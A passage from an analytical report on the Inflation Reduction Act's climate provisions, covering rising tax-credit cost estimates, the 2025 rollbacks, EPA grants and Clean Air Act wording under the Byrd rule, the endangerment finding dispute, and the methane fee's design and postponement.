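The official cost estimate for the tax credits was originally about $270 billion for 2022–2031. In January 2025, the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the cost at $825 billion for 2025–2035, according to Reuters' *US clean energy tax subsidies to cost $825 billion over 10 years*. Part of the increase comes from the change of period, because the later estimate drops the early years, when few people had yet claimed the credits. But CBO also raised its deficit projections for 2024–2033 by $428 billion in February 2024 because of developments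 affecting energy taxes. Of this, $224 billion came from the vehicle credits and lower gasoline tax revenue, and most of the rest came from higher expected investment in batteries, wind and solar power.

The original figure was low partly because of the reconciliation process. Congress passed the law under a budget resolution from 2021, so the Joint Committee on Taxation had to measure it against a 2021 baseline, which relied on data and forecasts from 2020 and early 2021. The committee's staff assumed developers would add 12 to 15 gigawatts of wind capacity a year, as they typically had in years when a credit was available. Later government forecasts, which included the effect of the new law, were much higher.

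The estimators also could not know how agencies would interpret the law or what other rules they would write. The Treasury's decision on leasing made the vehicle credits more expensive, and so did the stricter emissions standards for cars that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 2023. The standards would push manufacturers to sell more electric cars, and many of those sales would qualify for a credit. CBO gave the proposal only half weight because it was not yet final, but the proposal was still the largest reason for the increase in the vehicle estimate.

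The original cost estimate for the business vehicle credit was far off. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Summary of Estimated Revenue Impact of Bill* (2022) estimated that the credit would cost about $3.6 billion through 2031, and that all the clean vehicle provisions together would cost $14.2 billion. Three years later, the Congressional Research Service reported that repealing the business credit would save $104.5 billion, and that repealing the credits for new and used cars would save another $85.2 billion. The two sets of figures cover different periods and use different baselines, but adjusting for those differences would not close the gap.

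Outside groups reached similar or higher totals. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRA Energy Provisions Cost Could Double With New Emissions Rule* estimated $870 billion through 2031 for all the law's energy provisions, assuming the EPA finalized its car standards. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Budgetary Cost of Climate and energy provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act* (2023) raised its ten-year figure from $384.9 billion to $1,045 billion. The Tax Foundation cites government figures of about $1.2 trillion for 2025–2034, but these aren't directly comparable because they count the full cost of each credit, including the part that existed before 2022. A revenue estimate counts only the change a bill makes.

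Supporters could reasonably see the higher cost as a sign of success, since the government paid more because people built more factories and power plants. The increase had no legal consequence under the Byrd rule, because senators apply the rule when they vote on a bill, using the estimates available then. But it made the credits more politically vulnerable, because every upward revision increased the amount that a later Congress could save by repealing them.

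### No duty to cut emissions

The credits were voluntary, so a utility could ignore them, keep its coal plants running and owe the government nothing. The government set the size of the credits, but the emissions cuts and the total cost to the government depended on how people responded. A mandate instead sets the required result, and companies find out what it costs to meet.

Forecasters in 2022 expected a fairly strong response to the law. Dotson and Maghamfar collect three projections of how far US greenhouse gas emissions would fall from 2005 levels by 2030: 32% to 42% from Rhodium Group, a research firm; 37% to 41% from Energy Innovation, a think tank; and 42% from the REPEAT Project, an academic modeling group. In 2023, Bistline and colleagues compared nine models in *Science* and found reductions of 33% to 40% with the law, against 25% to 31% without it. Most of the expected reduction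 would therefore have happened anyway, and none of these forecasts reached the Biden administration's goal of halving emissions by 2030.

All of these figures are forecasts of what the whole law would do if it stayed in force. Congress rewrote the credits in July 2025, less than three years after creating them, so emissions in 2030 will not be a fair test of the models.

The evidence on investment is better, though much of it also rests on estimates. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that supported the law, cites $178 billion of investment in clean energy and transportation in the first three quarters of 2023. Some of that investment would have happened without the credits. The Congressional Budget Office's *Business Tax Credits for Wind and Solar Power* estimates that without the credits, investment in wind and solar power from 2024 to 2026 would be about one-third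 lower.

This is a large effect, but it means that about two-thirds of the investment would have gone ahead without the credits, and the owners of those projects can still claim them. CBO puts the cost of the wind and solar credits at $308 billion for 2026–2035, and a good part of that money pays for power that companies would have produced anyway. Senator Manchin's complaint about waste in the Clean Electricity Performance Program applies even more strongly here, because section 45Y has no minimum threshold and rewards every kilowatt-hour that a qualifying plant sells.

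In 2023, 487,990 people claimed the tax credit for a new electric car and received $6,709 on average, according to the Congressional Research Service. That comes to about $3.3 billion. The figures exclude leased cars and do not show how many of these buyers would have bought an electric car without the credit.

### What remains after the 2025 budget law

In July 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–21* (2025), which ended some of the credits early and restricted others. It cut back the credits for wind, solar and electric cars much more than those for nuclear power, geothermal power or batteries.

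| Credit | Under the 2022 law | Now |
|---|---|---|
| 45Y and 48E, wind and solar | Full credit if construction began by the end of 2033, or later if emissions stayed high | Construction must have begun by July 4, 2026, or the plant must be operating by December 31, 2027 |
| 45Y and 48E, other zero-emission power and (48E only) storage | Same as above | Full credit if construction begins by the end of 2033, 75% in 2034, 50% in 2035, then nothing |
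| 45X, wind components | Full credit through 2029, then a phase-out through 2032 | Nothing for components produced and sold after 2027 |
| 45X, solar and battery components | Full credit through 2029, then a phase-out through 2032 | Same dates, with new limits on foreign suppliers |
| 45X, critical minerals | No end date | Full credit through 2030, then a phase-out through 2033 |
| 30D, new electric cars | Through 2032 | Nothing for cars acquired after September 30, 2025 |

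The credits for used and business vehicles also ended on September 30, 2025. The construction deadline for wind and solar has passed, so a developer who has not started a project must finish it by the end of 2027 to qualify. Plants that qualified in time keep the production credit for the full ten years, as long as they meet the other conditions. Direct payment is still available for the remaining credits.

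Republicans also abandoned the principle that the credits should be neutral between technologies. Fuel cells can now earn a 30% investment credit whatever their emissions. Producers of metallurgical coal, which is used to make steel, can claim the manufacturing credit at 2.5% of their production costs through 2029. Rhodium Group expects the law as a whole to reduce clean energy deployment and raise emissions.

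The new limits on foreign suppliers are among the most elaborate conditions in either law. They deny credits to companies under the control or strong influence of certain foreign entities, mainly those tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They also limit how much a project can buy from such entities. For a power plant or storage project, the owner calculates:

ratio = (cost of all manufactured products − cost of those from prohibited entities) ÷ cost of all manufactured products

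A power plant needs a ratio of at least 40% if construction begins in 2026 and at least 60% if it begins after 2029. The minimum for storage rises from 55% to 75% over the same period. If a battery project that begins construction in 2026 uses $100 million of manufactured products, at least $55 million must come from suppliers that are not prohibited entities.

An owner can rely on a certificate that the supplier must sign under penalty of perjury, and a supplier that knowingly gives false information can be fined. Some obligations continue after construction. An owner who received the investment credit for a plant may have to repay all of it if, within ten years, the owner makes a payment under a contract that gives a prohibited entity effective control of the plant.

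## EPA grants and new wording in the Clean Air Act

The tax credits made clean energy cheaper but did not change pollution law. Another part of the Inflation Reduction Act gave money to EPA and amended the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The drafters wanted to pay for emissions cuts. They also wanted the statute to identify greenhouse gases as air pollutants, because EPA's power to regulate them depends on that. The Byrd rule allowed the spending, but it allowed the wording only as a necessary term or condition of it.

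### Seven new sections

According to Dotson and Maghamfar, the law gave EPA $41.457 billion to spend through fiscal year 2031, at a time when the agency's annual budget was more than $9 billion. About $40.6 billion of this went to seven new sections of the Clean Air Act.

| Section | Program | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | Zero-emission heavy vehicles, such as school buses and garbage trucks | $1 billion |
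| 133 | Cleaner equipment and climate planning at ports | $3 billion |
| 134 | Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund | $27 billion |
| 135 | Low Emissions Electricity Program | $87 million |
| 136 | Methane cuts in the oil and gas industry | $1.55 billion, plus a fee on emissions |
| 137 | State, local and tribal climate plans | $5 billion |
| 138 | Environmental and climate justice grants for community groups | $3 billion |

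The Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund took nearly two-thirds of EPA's money. Congress meant it to support a national network of green banks, which finance clean energy projects that struggle to get ordinary loans. Nonprofit lenders would receive $20 billion. The other $7 billion was for clean technology in low-income and disadvantaged communities, and states, cities and tribes could apply for it as well as nonprofit lenders. The nonprofits had to favor projects that lacked access to financing and relend repayments, so the fund could keep operating long after EPA had paid out the grants.

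This was an easy case under the Byrd rule because federal grants of $27 billion obviously affect the budget, and the rules on who could receive the money were terms of the grants. Senator Tom Carper, who chaired the committee responsible, announced before the floor debate that the parliamentarian had approved the fund, the methane program and the environmental justice grants.

The drafters put all seven programs inside the Clean Air Act so that its general provisions would apply automatically. Free-standing law would have had the same budget effect. The Act already let EPA write regulations, demand records, issue subpoenas and seek penalties, and it let citizens sue if the agency neglected a duty. Dotson and Maghamfar doubt that a budget bill could have created such powers. The methane section originally had its own clause letting EPA write regulations, but the drafters deleted it because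 the Act already had one.

The same approach worked for wages. An existing section of the Clean Air Act already directed EPA to ensure that workers on projects assisted under the Act were paid prevailing wages, so the new grants, unlike the tax credits, needed no wage language of their own.

### The $45 million provision that fell

The Byrd rule removed only one provision related to the Clean Air Act. The House version gave EPA $45 million to carry out nine existing sections of the Act with respect to greenhouse gases. The Senate version cut the list to eight sections and named six gases. Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia tried to strike the provision, but a majority of the Senate voted to keep it.

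Opponents then took their case to the parliamentarian, who heard arguments about how each of the many sections related to each of the gases and advised that the provision was "overbroad." On August 6, 2022, Senator Graham included its nine lines of text in his point of order, and they came out of the bill. The provision had enough votes to pass, so it was removed because of the Byrd rule.

The advice most likely reflects the merely incidental test, since "overbroad" is not itself one of the rule's six tests and the provision plainly changed federal spending. Eight sections and six gases raise 48 questions about whether a particular section covers a particular gas, and some of the answers could affect whole industries. The $45 million was small by comparison, so the provision could easily look like it was mainly a statement about the reach of the Clean Air Act, with the spending secondary.

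### Narrower wording that survived

The new grant programs had to specify which gases the money was for. The House bill mostly used the term "greenhouse gas" without defining it. As Senate negotiators examined the bill under the Byrd rule, they asked whether the undefined term might expand the list of gases EPA had sought to regulate. Water vapor, for instance, is scientifically a greenhouse gas.

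The first public Senate draft took its definition of greenhouse gases from the Act's renewable fuel program. That definition lists six gases and lets EPA add more. Some negotiators objected that Congress had written the program so that it would not affect the regulation of greenhouse gases elsewhere. They also worried that EPA could use the definition to regulate without first making an endangerment finding, the normally required formal judgment that a pollutant threatens public health or welfare.

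The negotiators settled on a fixed list of greenhouse gases, which each new section defines as "the air pollutants carbon dioxide, hydrofluorocarbons, methane, nitrous oxide, perfluorocarbons, and sulfur hexafluoride." EPA had already found that these six gases endanger the public. The list is a term of the spending because it restricts what the grants can pay for. The drafters could not add it to the Clean Air Act's general definitions, because no spending in the bill depended on a change there.

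The words "air pollutants" are harder to justify as a budget term, because the grants would cover the same six gases without them. They stayed in the bill, though a strict reading of the rule might have led to their removal, like that of "tuition-paying", which Democrats removed from the 2017 tax bill. The rule applies only if a senator objects, but Dotson and Maghamfar think the definition complied regardless.

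The $18 million appropriation in section 135 is the most surprising provision to survive. The section gave EPA $1 million to assess how far emissions from electricity would fall through fiscal year 2031, and $18 million to ensure reductions "through use of the existing authorities of this Act," incorporating that assessment. The $18 million was less than the removed provision would have given, and the phrase "existing authorities" could cover more than eight sections. The House version had limited the reductions to electricity, but the drafters deleted that limit before the Senate took up the bill.

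The $18 million provision probably survived because it funded a specific program and built on a specific assessment. It also named no sections, so opponents had no list to challenge. Still, the difference between the two provisions is small. A drafter could reasonably conclude that it's safer to fund one program under existing law than to list every power the agency might use, but the parliamentarian may not always agree.

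### The argument about EPA's power

The new wording mattered because of *West Virginia v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court decided weeks before the Senate vote in 2022. The Court held that section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which covers power plants and other stationary sources, did not allow EPA to impose a cap-and-trade program that would transform the country's energy system, though EPA could still require pollution controls. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

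The Court also left in place *Massachusetts v. EPA*, its 5–4 decision in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. But Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas had written that the decision was wrong, and supporters of regulation wanted to protect it. Dotson and Maghamfar argue that the 2022 definitions protect it, because Congress has called the six gases air pollutants in the Act itself.

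They draw a second argument from the spending. The law gave EPA $5 million for grants to states that adopt greenhouse gas and zero-emission vehicle standards under section 177 of the Act, which lets other states copy California's vehicle standards. California's standards need a federal waiver because the Act otherwise preempts state emission standards for new vehicles, but it preempts only standards that limit air pollutants. By paying states to use section 177 for greenhouse gases, Congress therefore assumed that these gases are air pollutants and that EPA can regulate their emission from vehicles.

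Courts sometimes treat funding as approval of a power an agency already claims. The Supreme Court said in 1944 that the appropriation must "plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed." Dotson and Maghamfar think the vehicle money meets this standard, since Congress named the activity and knew about earlier disputes over California's powers. They make a similar argument about the $18 million in section 135, which they say requires EPA to use regulation to cut emissions further. The methane fee also supports their case, because Congress tied an exemption from the fee to EPA's methane rules under section 111.

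They also make an economic argument that doesn't depend on definitions. EPA has to consider whether a technology works and what it costs when it sets many of its standards. If federal money makes carbon capture or electric trucks cheaper, the agency can justify a stricter standard without new legal power. In 2022 EPA announced it would write tougher greenhouse gas standards for heavy vehicles because of the new law.

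The Environmental Defense Fund (2022), an advocacy group that supported the new wording, called it an "emphatic reaffirmation" of EPA's duty to cut climate pollution. But the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Clean Air Act Amendments Minimally Impact EPA's Authority* argued that the amendments made no significant substantive change to the law, and could not have done so in a reconciliation bill. An unnamed lawyer quoted in *Lawyer*, an item from the agricultural news service Pro Farmer, said the amendments simply provided money and that regulatory mandates would have violated the Byrd rule.

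The critics have a point, because the definition's supporters had to present it as a term of some grants to get it past the Byrd rule. That makes it awkward to argue afterwards that the same words settle the scope of EPA's power over much of the economy. If they did, their policy effect would have been far larger than their budget effect.

Dotson and Maghamfar answer that the wording restated existing law and so did not need to create any power. They accept that Congress gave EPA no new authority over vehicle emissions and did not directly address the holding in *West Virginia*. They also warn courts not to treat the definition's absence from the Act's main regulatory sections as evidence that Congress wanted to exclude greenhouse gases from those sections, since the Byrd rule kept the definition out.

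That is a fair answer, but it treats the wording as evidence of what Congress believed in 2022, which is much weaker than a grant of power. Inside EPA's *Climate Law Shores Up EPA's Threshold GHG Authority But Silent On Scope* (2022) similarly argued that the wording helps EPA show that it can regulate greenhouse gases at all, but leaves open how far it can go.

### The endangerment dispute

EPA now rejects the broader reading. In 2009 the agency found that greenhouse gases endanger the public and that new motor vehicles contribute to the problem, which obliged it to set vehicle standards. The Trump administration proposed rescinding that finding in 2025 and rescinded it on February 12, 2026. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) also repealed all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks, effective April 20.

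EPA argues that section 202(a), the part of the Act on new vehicles, covers only pollution that causes harm through local or regional exposure. It also argues that US vehicle emissions affect the climate too little to count and that regulating them would be futile, and it invokes the major questions doctrine. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its legal case, Congress never meant the agency to regulate greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. The two-page document cites *West Virginia* but does not mention the 2022 amendments.

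EPA's argument avoids a direct conflict with the new definitions. According to *Eliminating the Foundation*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental law program (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), EPA now reads *Massachusetts* as a decision about the Act's general definition of "air pollutant" and uses a narrower definition for section 202(a) that excludes greenhouse gases. On this view, carbon dioxide can be an air pollutant when EPA funds cleaner port equipment but not when it regulates cars. Kranz and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with *Massachusetts*, which was a case about vehicles under section 202(a).

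The 2022 law is more useful against the claim that Congress has never spoken clearly. Kranz and colleagues write that Congress never rejected EPA's authority and "built on that authority in subsequent legislation." The $5 million for state vehicle standards is probably the best example, because it is hard to see what the money was for if the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases from cars. But EPA says the rescission will save $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs, and a court that expects a clear statement from Congress on a question of that size may not accept a $5 million grant program as one.

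Other readers of the law give the wording little weight. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (July 2026) says that Congress has funded climate research since the late 1970s but has not directed agencies to regulate greenhouse gases. It says Congress could still pass a law specifying whether greenhouse gases are air pollutants. Congress would have little need for such a law if the 2022 definitions had settled the question for the whole Act.

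States, cities and environmental groups have challenged the rescission in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. By mid-August 2026 the court had set no schedule for the main briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. The law firm Davis Polk expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. Even a win for EPA might not settle every argument about the 2022 wording, because only the vehicle standards depended directly on the 2009 finding. EPA's authority over power plants and oil and gas facilities rests on separate findings under section 111.

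### The fate of the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund

Under President Biden, EPA awarded the fund's $20 billion for green banks to eight organizations and placed the money in accounts at Citibank. On March 11, 2025, the Trump administration's EPA notified the organizations that it was ending their grants, citing concerns about fraud and waste and saying the grants did not match the agency's priorities.

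The recipients had already sued, and in April 2025 a federal district judge ordered EPA not to act on the notices while the case continued. In July, Congress used another reconciliation bill to repeal the fund's section of the Clean Air Act, including its copy of the greenhouse gas definition. The repeal also took back the fund's "unobligated balances," the money EPA had not yet committed. EPA had committed the $20 billion long before, so EPA and the recipients disagree about whether the repeal affects it.

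Three judges of the D.C. Circuit threw out the district judge's order in September 2025. In December the full court agreed to rehear the case and restored the order. On August 4, 2026, it upheld the ban on ending the grants by six votes to four. In *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2026), the court wrote that EPA had tried to end the grants "based solely on a policy disagreement" with the law that created them, and had likely violated a mandatory spending requirement set by Congress in doing so.

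The court was much less united on the repeal. Five judges thought it did not affect money that recipients already had. Four thought EPA could now probably end the grants without violating the repealed section. One of those four, Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan, would have sided with the recipients if Congress had not repealed the section. With him, seven of the ten judges would have upheld the ban under the original law.

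The tenth judge, Patricia Millett, voted to keep the ban but doubted that a court could make EPA use other funds to administer the grants, since the repeal had also taken away the money for running the program. Her vote left the court split five to five on the rest of the order, which stayed in force because an equally divided court affirms the lower court's decision.

Grants are exposed to this kind of dispute, while tax credits mostly are not. A company that meets the conditions for a credit claims it on a tax return, whereas a green bank needs EPA to choose it, sign an agreement with it and administer that agreement for years, even if a new administration opposes the program.

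The administration asked the Supreme Court on November 2, 2026, to review the ruling. According to Johansson's *EPA climate grants* (2026), the administration's first question is whether the recipients should have sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims for money against the government. The second is whether a law Congress has repealed can still support the order protecting the grants. In Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words*, Olivia Guarna considers the August ruling a major victory for the recipients but sees good reason to expect the Supreme Court to disagree about which court should hear the case.

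Phillis (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*, that about $16 billion is still at stake. As of December 3, the Supreme Court had not said whether it would take the case. EPA cannot end the grants in the meantime, but the recipients cannot spend the money because a separate agreement keeps it frozen.

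## The methane fee

Most of the new Clean Air Act sections only provided funding. Section 136 also imposed a fee on oil and gas companies for the methane they released, and it was the closest the Inflation Reduction Act came to regulating emissions. The fee was the federal government's first direct charge, fee or tax on greenhouse gases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2026). Congress has since postponed it to 2034, and no company seems to have paid it.

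Methane is the main component of natural gas. It escapes when equipment leaks, when operators vent it, and when flares burn it incompletely. Over 100 years it warms the planet 28 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide, and over 20 years 84 times as much. Oil and gas systems produce about 30% of US methane emissions and 4% of all US greenhouse gas emissions.

### Who would pay, and how much

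The fee covers nine types of facility, from offshore platforms to gas export terminals. It applies only to facilities that report emitting more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year to EPA, or about 890 tonnes of methane if they emit no other greenhouse gas. In onshore production, a "facility" means all of a company's wells in one geological basin, so it can include thousands of separate sites. Congress left out the local networks that deliver gas to homes, although they would rank third in methane emissions among the facility types if included.

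A facility pays only for methane above a threshold, which depends on how much gas it sells or handles. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets these thresholds:

| Type of facility | Methane it can emit without paying |
|---|---|
| Onshore and offshore production | 0.20% of the gas it sells, or 10 tonnes per million barrels of oil if it sells no gas |
| Gathering and boosting, processing, liquefied gas storage, liquefied gas import and export | 0.05% of the gas sold from or through it |
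| Transmission pipelines, transmission compressors, underground storage | 0.11% of the gas sold from or through it |

Dotson and Maghamfar report that the drafters took these thresholds from voluntary goals that many oil and gas companies had already adopted.

The 2022 law set the rate at $900 per tonne of methane for 2024, $1,200 for 2025 and $1,500 for 2026 and every later year, with no adjustment for inflation. The top rate works out at $54 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is similar to the rates in recent carbon tax bills. For a facility that sells gas, the calculation in EPA's *Waste Emissions Charge for Petroleum and Natural Gas Systems* (2024) comes to:

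fee = rate × (tonnes of methane emitted − gas sold × threshold × 0.0192)

Here the gas is in thousands of cubic feet, and 0.0192 is the weight in tonnes of a thousand cubic feet of methane.

Under the original schedule, for example, a production facility that sells 100 billion cubic feet of gas in 2026 has a threshold of 0.20% of that, or 200 million cubic feet, which weighs 3,840 tonnes. If it emits 6,000 tonnes of methane, it pays the fee on the 2,160 tonnes above the threshold and owes $3.24 million. The same emissions in 2024 would have cost it $1.94 million. Until its emissions fall to the threshold, each tonne of methane it prevents saves it $1,500, and it may also be able to sell the gas.

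Companies can also offset one facility against another. In an example from EPA, one subsidiary is 2,200 tonnes over its thresholds, and two others with the same parent company are together 1,850 tonnes under theirs. The group pays for 350 tonnes, or $315,000 at the 2024 rate, instead of $1.98 million. This makes the fee more like a charge on a company's overall performance, and the company can cut emissions wherever it is cheapest.

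All these limits shrank the fee considerably. The Congressional Research Service reproduces EPA's estimates, which use 2022 reports and assume that companies do not respond to the fee:

| | Facilities | Methane (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Report in a covered segment | 2,112 | 58.8 |
| Above 25,000 tonnes | 954 | 39.2 |
| Above their own threshold | about 507 | 26.9 |
| Still owe money after offsetting | about 364 | 19.9 |

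The fee therefore applied to about a third of the methane that these facilities reported, or 0.3% of total US greenhouse gas emissions. The reports leave out a lot of methane, partly because small facilities don't have to file them. EPA's national inventory puts methane from the same parts of the industry at 188 million tonnes.

### Why a fee could pass where a limit could not

Section 136 calculates what a producer owes the Treasury using a threshold for methane emissions of 0.20% of the gas it sells. A producer at 0.30% owes money but breaks no law. Deleting the threshold would change how much the government collects, so the threshold is a term of the fee. If Congress had instead ordered producers to stay below 0.20%, the order would very likely have failed the Byrd rule, as would a plain clean electricity standard.

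The fee also allowed Congress to strengthen methane reporting. A reporting requirement on its own would have been extraneous, but EPA needed to know how much methane each facility emitted to calculate the fee. Section 136 gave the agency two years to revise its reporting rules so that they used empirical data and accurately reflected total emissions. Several studies had found that the industry's methane emissions were much higher than the official figures. Dotson and Maghamfar point out that better data could have raised more revenue than the official estimate, which tied the requirement directly to the budget. EPA issued the revised rules in May 2024.

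The parliamentarian's reasons for approving the methane program are not public, but the decision fits her office's general acceptance of taxes.

### The exemption for companies that follow EPA's rules

EPA already had a separate power to limit methane from oil and gas under section 111 of the Clean Air Act. The agency sets standards directly for new and modified equipment. For existing equipment, it issues guidelines, and each state writes a plan to apply them. The regulations it completed in March 2024 require operators to check for leaks regularly and phase out routine flaring at new oil wells. They also created a "super emitter" program, in which certified outside groups use remote sensing to report very large leaks.

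Section 136 exempts a facility from the fee if it complies with these regulations, but only after EPA decides that two conditions hold. Methane standards and state plans must be in effect "in all States," and complying with them must cut emissions at least as much as the rule EPA proposed in November 2021 would have. If either condition later fails, the facility has to pay again.

Under the second condition, companies pay more if EPA's methane regulations are less strict than the 2021 proposal. A budget bill could hardly have ordered EPA to keep the regulations that strict, but it could give companies that wanted to avoid the fee a reason to accept strict regulations and to press their states to adopt them quickly. The exemption still counts as a term of the fee because it determines who pays.

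EPA first read "in all States" literally, so one slow state could have blocked the exemption for companies everywhere. Its final rule on the fee, from November 2024, instead let companies qualify state by state. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Final Rule Implementing the Waste Emissions Charge* explains that EPA wanted to give each state a reason to move promptly. The rule also limited the exemption to companies in states where the plan's compliance deadline had passed.

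Under the proposed rule, a facility would have lost its exemption for any violation, however minor. The final rule counted mainly violations likely to increase emissions, and a company lost the exemption only for the quarter in which the violation occurred. At a large production facility, the company lost it only for the site with the violation.

EPA expected the exemption to become available in 2029 at the earliest. It also expected most companies that met the regulations to fall below the fee's thresholds anyway. The exemption would never have covered about 20 of the roughly 364 facilities likely to owe the fee, because the 2024 regulations do not apply to offshore production, transmission pipelines or liquefied gas facilities.

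### The better the fee works, the less it raises

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the fee would raise $6.35 billion from 2022 to 2031, according to Dotson and Maghamfar. The same section gave EPA $1.55 billion to help the industry cut its emissions, about a quarter of the expected revenue. Companies could use this aid to replace leaky equipment, monitor methane, plug old wells or prepare their reports.

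Congress reserved $700 million of the aid for conventional wells that produce so little that they barely make money. Low-producing wells supply only 6% of the country's oil and gas but release roughly half of the industry's methane, according to *EPA to Loosen Methane Rules, Boosting Pollution From Oil and Gas Wells* (Cuadros, 2026). Some of their owners were probably too small to owe the fee, so the aid could reach emissions that the fee missed. EPA and the Department of Energy had awarded $1.36 billion of the $1.55 billion in aid by December 2024.

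The fee and the aid both aimed to reduce the emissions that brought in the revenue. If the facility in the example cuts its methane from 6,000 tonnes to 3,840, the policy has succeeded and the Treasury receives nothing from it. Every corrective fee, meaning one designed to discourage what it charges for, has this problem. Revenue is the rate multiplied by the quantity charged, and a higher rate reduces that quantity. Raising a fee by 10% brings in more revenue only if chargeable emissions fall by less than about 9%.

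EPA estimated that if no company had responded, the fee would have applied to 19.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (about 710,000 tonnes of methane), which would have brought in roughly $640 million at the 2024 rate and $1.07 billion at the 2026 rate. EPA instead expected an average of about $525 million a year from 2024 to 2027, and little after that because most facilities would be exempt. It expected 99.7% of the emissions cuts to come from measures such as better equipment, which would cost companies less than paying the fee, and almost none from lower production. EPA also expected the fee to raise natural gas prices by no more than 0.04% from 2024 to 2027, which makes the warnings about consumer costs look overstated.

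This creates a problem under the merely incidental test, because a more effective fee has a larger policy effect and a smaller budget effect. A fee of $1 million per tonne would raise almost nothing, because nearly every company would stop emitting above its threshold or shut down. It would be a ban in practice, and a parliamentarian would have good reason to treat it as one.

The methane fee was far from that extreme. Companies could realistically pay $1,500 a tonne, and the official estimate assumed that many would. The exemption was the weaker point, because Congress had designed the fee so that much of its revenue would disappear once the regulations were in force. But the estimate senators had in 2022 was the one that counted, and its $6.35 billion was a real budget effect, even if EPA's later figures suggest it was too high.

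Drafters can also reduce the tension by charging for every tonne, not only those above a threshold. The facility in the example would then owe $9 million at first and $5.76 million after its cuts. It would still save $1,500 for each tonne it prevented, so its incentive to cut emissions would be the same, but the government would keep a steady source of revenue. The disadvantage is political, since even the cleanest companies would have to pay. Drafters of a tax meant to make AI companies more careful would face the same choice.

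### How Congress stopped the fee

EPA published its rule for collecting the fee on November 18, 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The rule was recent enough for the new Congress to use the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a new agency rule without a filibuster. Both chambers passed a resolution canceling the rule in February 2025, and Trump signed it on March 14.

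The resolution cancelled the rule but not the fee, which was still in the Clean Air Act. EPA had a legal duty to collect the fee but no rule on how to do it, and the Congressional Review Act barred it from issuing another rule that was "substantially the same." The reconciliation law of July 2025 removed the immediate conflict by changing the fee's first year from 2024 to 2034. It also repealed the aid for the industry and took back any money that EPA had not yet committed.

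Companies would have made their first payments on September 2, 2025, for their 2024 emissions. By then the rule was no longer in effect and Congress had delayed the fee's start date, so the government almost certainly never collected anything.

The oil industry had wanted more than a delay. In May 2025 the head of the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group, said he hoped the final bill would repeal the fee permanently. According to *How the Oil Industry Is Pushing EPA to 'Effectively Gut' Methane Rules* (Santarsiero, 2026), Republicans kept the fee because they needed its revenue to pay for tax cuts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the delay gave up ten years of revenue. Companies pay for each year's emissions in the following year, so the first money would now arrive in 2035, after the bill's budget window closes.

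The Byrd rule is a more likely reason for the ten-year delay. A permanent repeal would have reduced federal revenue every year after the budget window, so the responsible committee would have needed lasting savings elsewhere in its part of the bill. The delay kept that later revenue, at least on paper.

Companies may well not pay in 2034 either. To collect the fee, EPA would need a rule that differs enough from the cancelled one, but section 136 fixes the rates, the thresholds and who has to pay. The Congressional Research Service notes that two other agencies replaced cancelled rules that a statute required them to issue, by changing the parts that Congress had objected to. Whether EPA could do the same is uncertain. The fee also depends on emissions reports, which EPA proposed in September 2025 to suspend for the oil and gas industry until January 1, 2034.

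### What happened to the methane regulations

EPA's regulations under section 111 have outlasted the fee, though in a weaker form. The agency completed them in March 2024, too early for the new Congress to cancel them by the same expedited procedure. The Trump administration has had to change them through new rules, which involve public comment and can be challenged in court.

EPA began in July 2025 by postponing several equipment requirements and the super emitter program by 18 months, and it confirmed those delays later that year. States now have until January 22, 2027, instead of March 2026, to submit their plans for existing wells and equipment.

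In April 2026 EPA loosened the requirements for flares and vented gas. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Finalizes Weakened Standards for OOOO Rules* found that this final version was weaker than the one the Trump administration had first proposed. (OOOO is the heading of these standards in the federal regulations.)

EPA proposed a much larger change on October 27, 2026. It would end the super emitter program and create separate standards for different kinds of well, possibly based on how much they produce. Oil producers would no longer have to send all the gas that comes up with their oil to a pipeline for sale, and could burn it instead as long as the flare destroys 95% of it. EPA says the proposal would save $45 billion and add 210 million barrels of oil production. President Trump announced it while campaigning in Texas a week before the midterm elections, according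 to NPR's *Trump administration wants to remove regulations on a super planet-heating gas* (2026).

The regulations have proved harder to remove than the fee, but timing explains much of the difference, so this does not show that mandates are always safer. EPA took more than two years to write the rule for collecting the fee, and finished so late that the next Congress could overturn it with a quick vote. Had EPA finished in early 2024, opponents would have needed to change the statute to stop the first payments. They had the votes to do that in July 2025, but the regulations would have been harder to repeal through a budget bill, because repealing a mandate runs into the same Byrd rule problem as creating one.

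Companies can use the exemption from the fee only if the regulations cut emissions as much as the 2021 proposal would have. EPA may struggle to show this if it adopts its October proposal. More companies could then owe the fee in 2034 than if the stricter regulations had stayed in force, unless Congress postpones the fee again.

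## The 2025 repeal and the limits on undoing climate law

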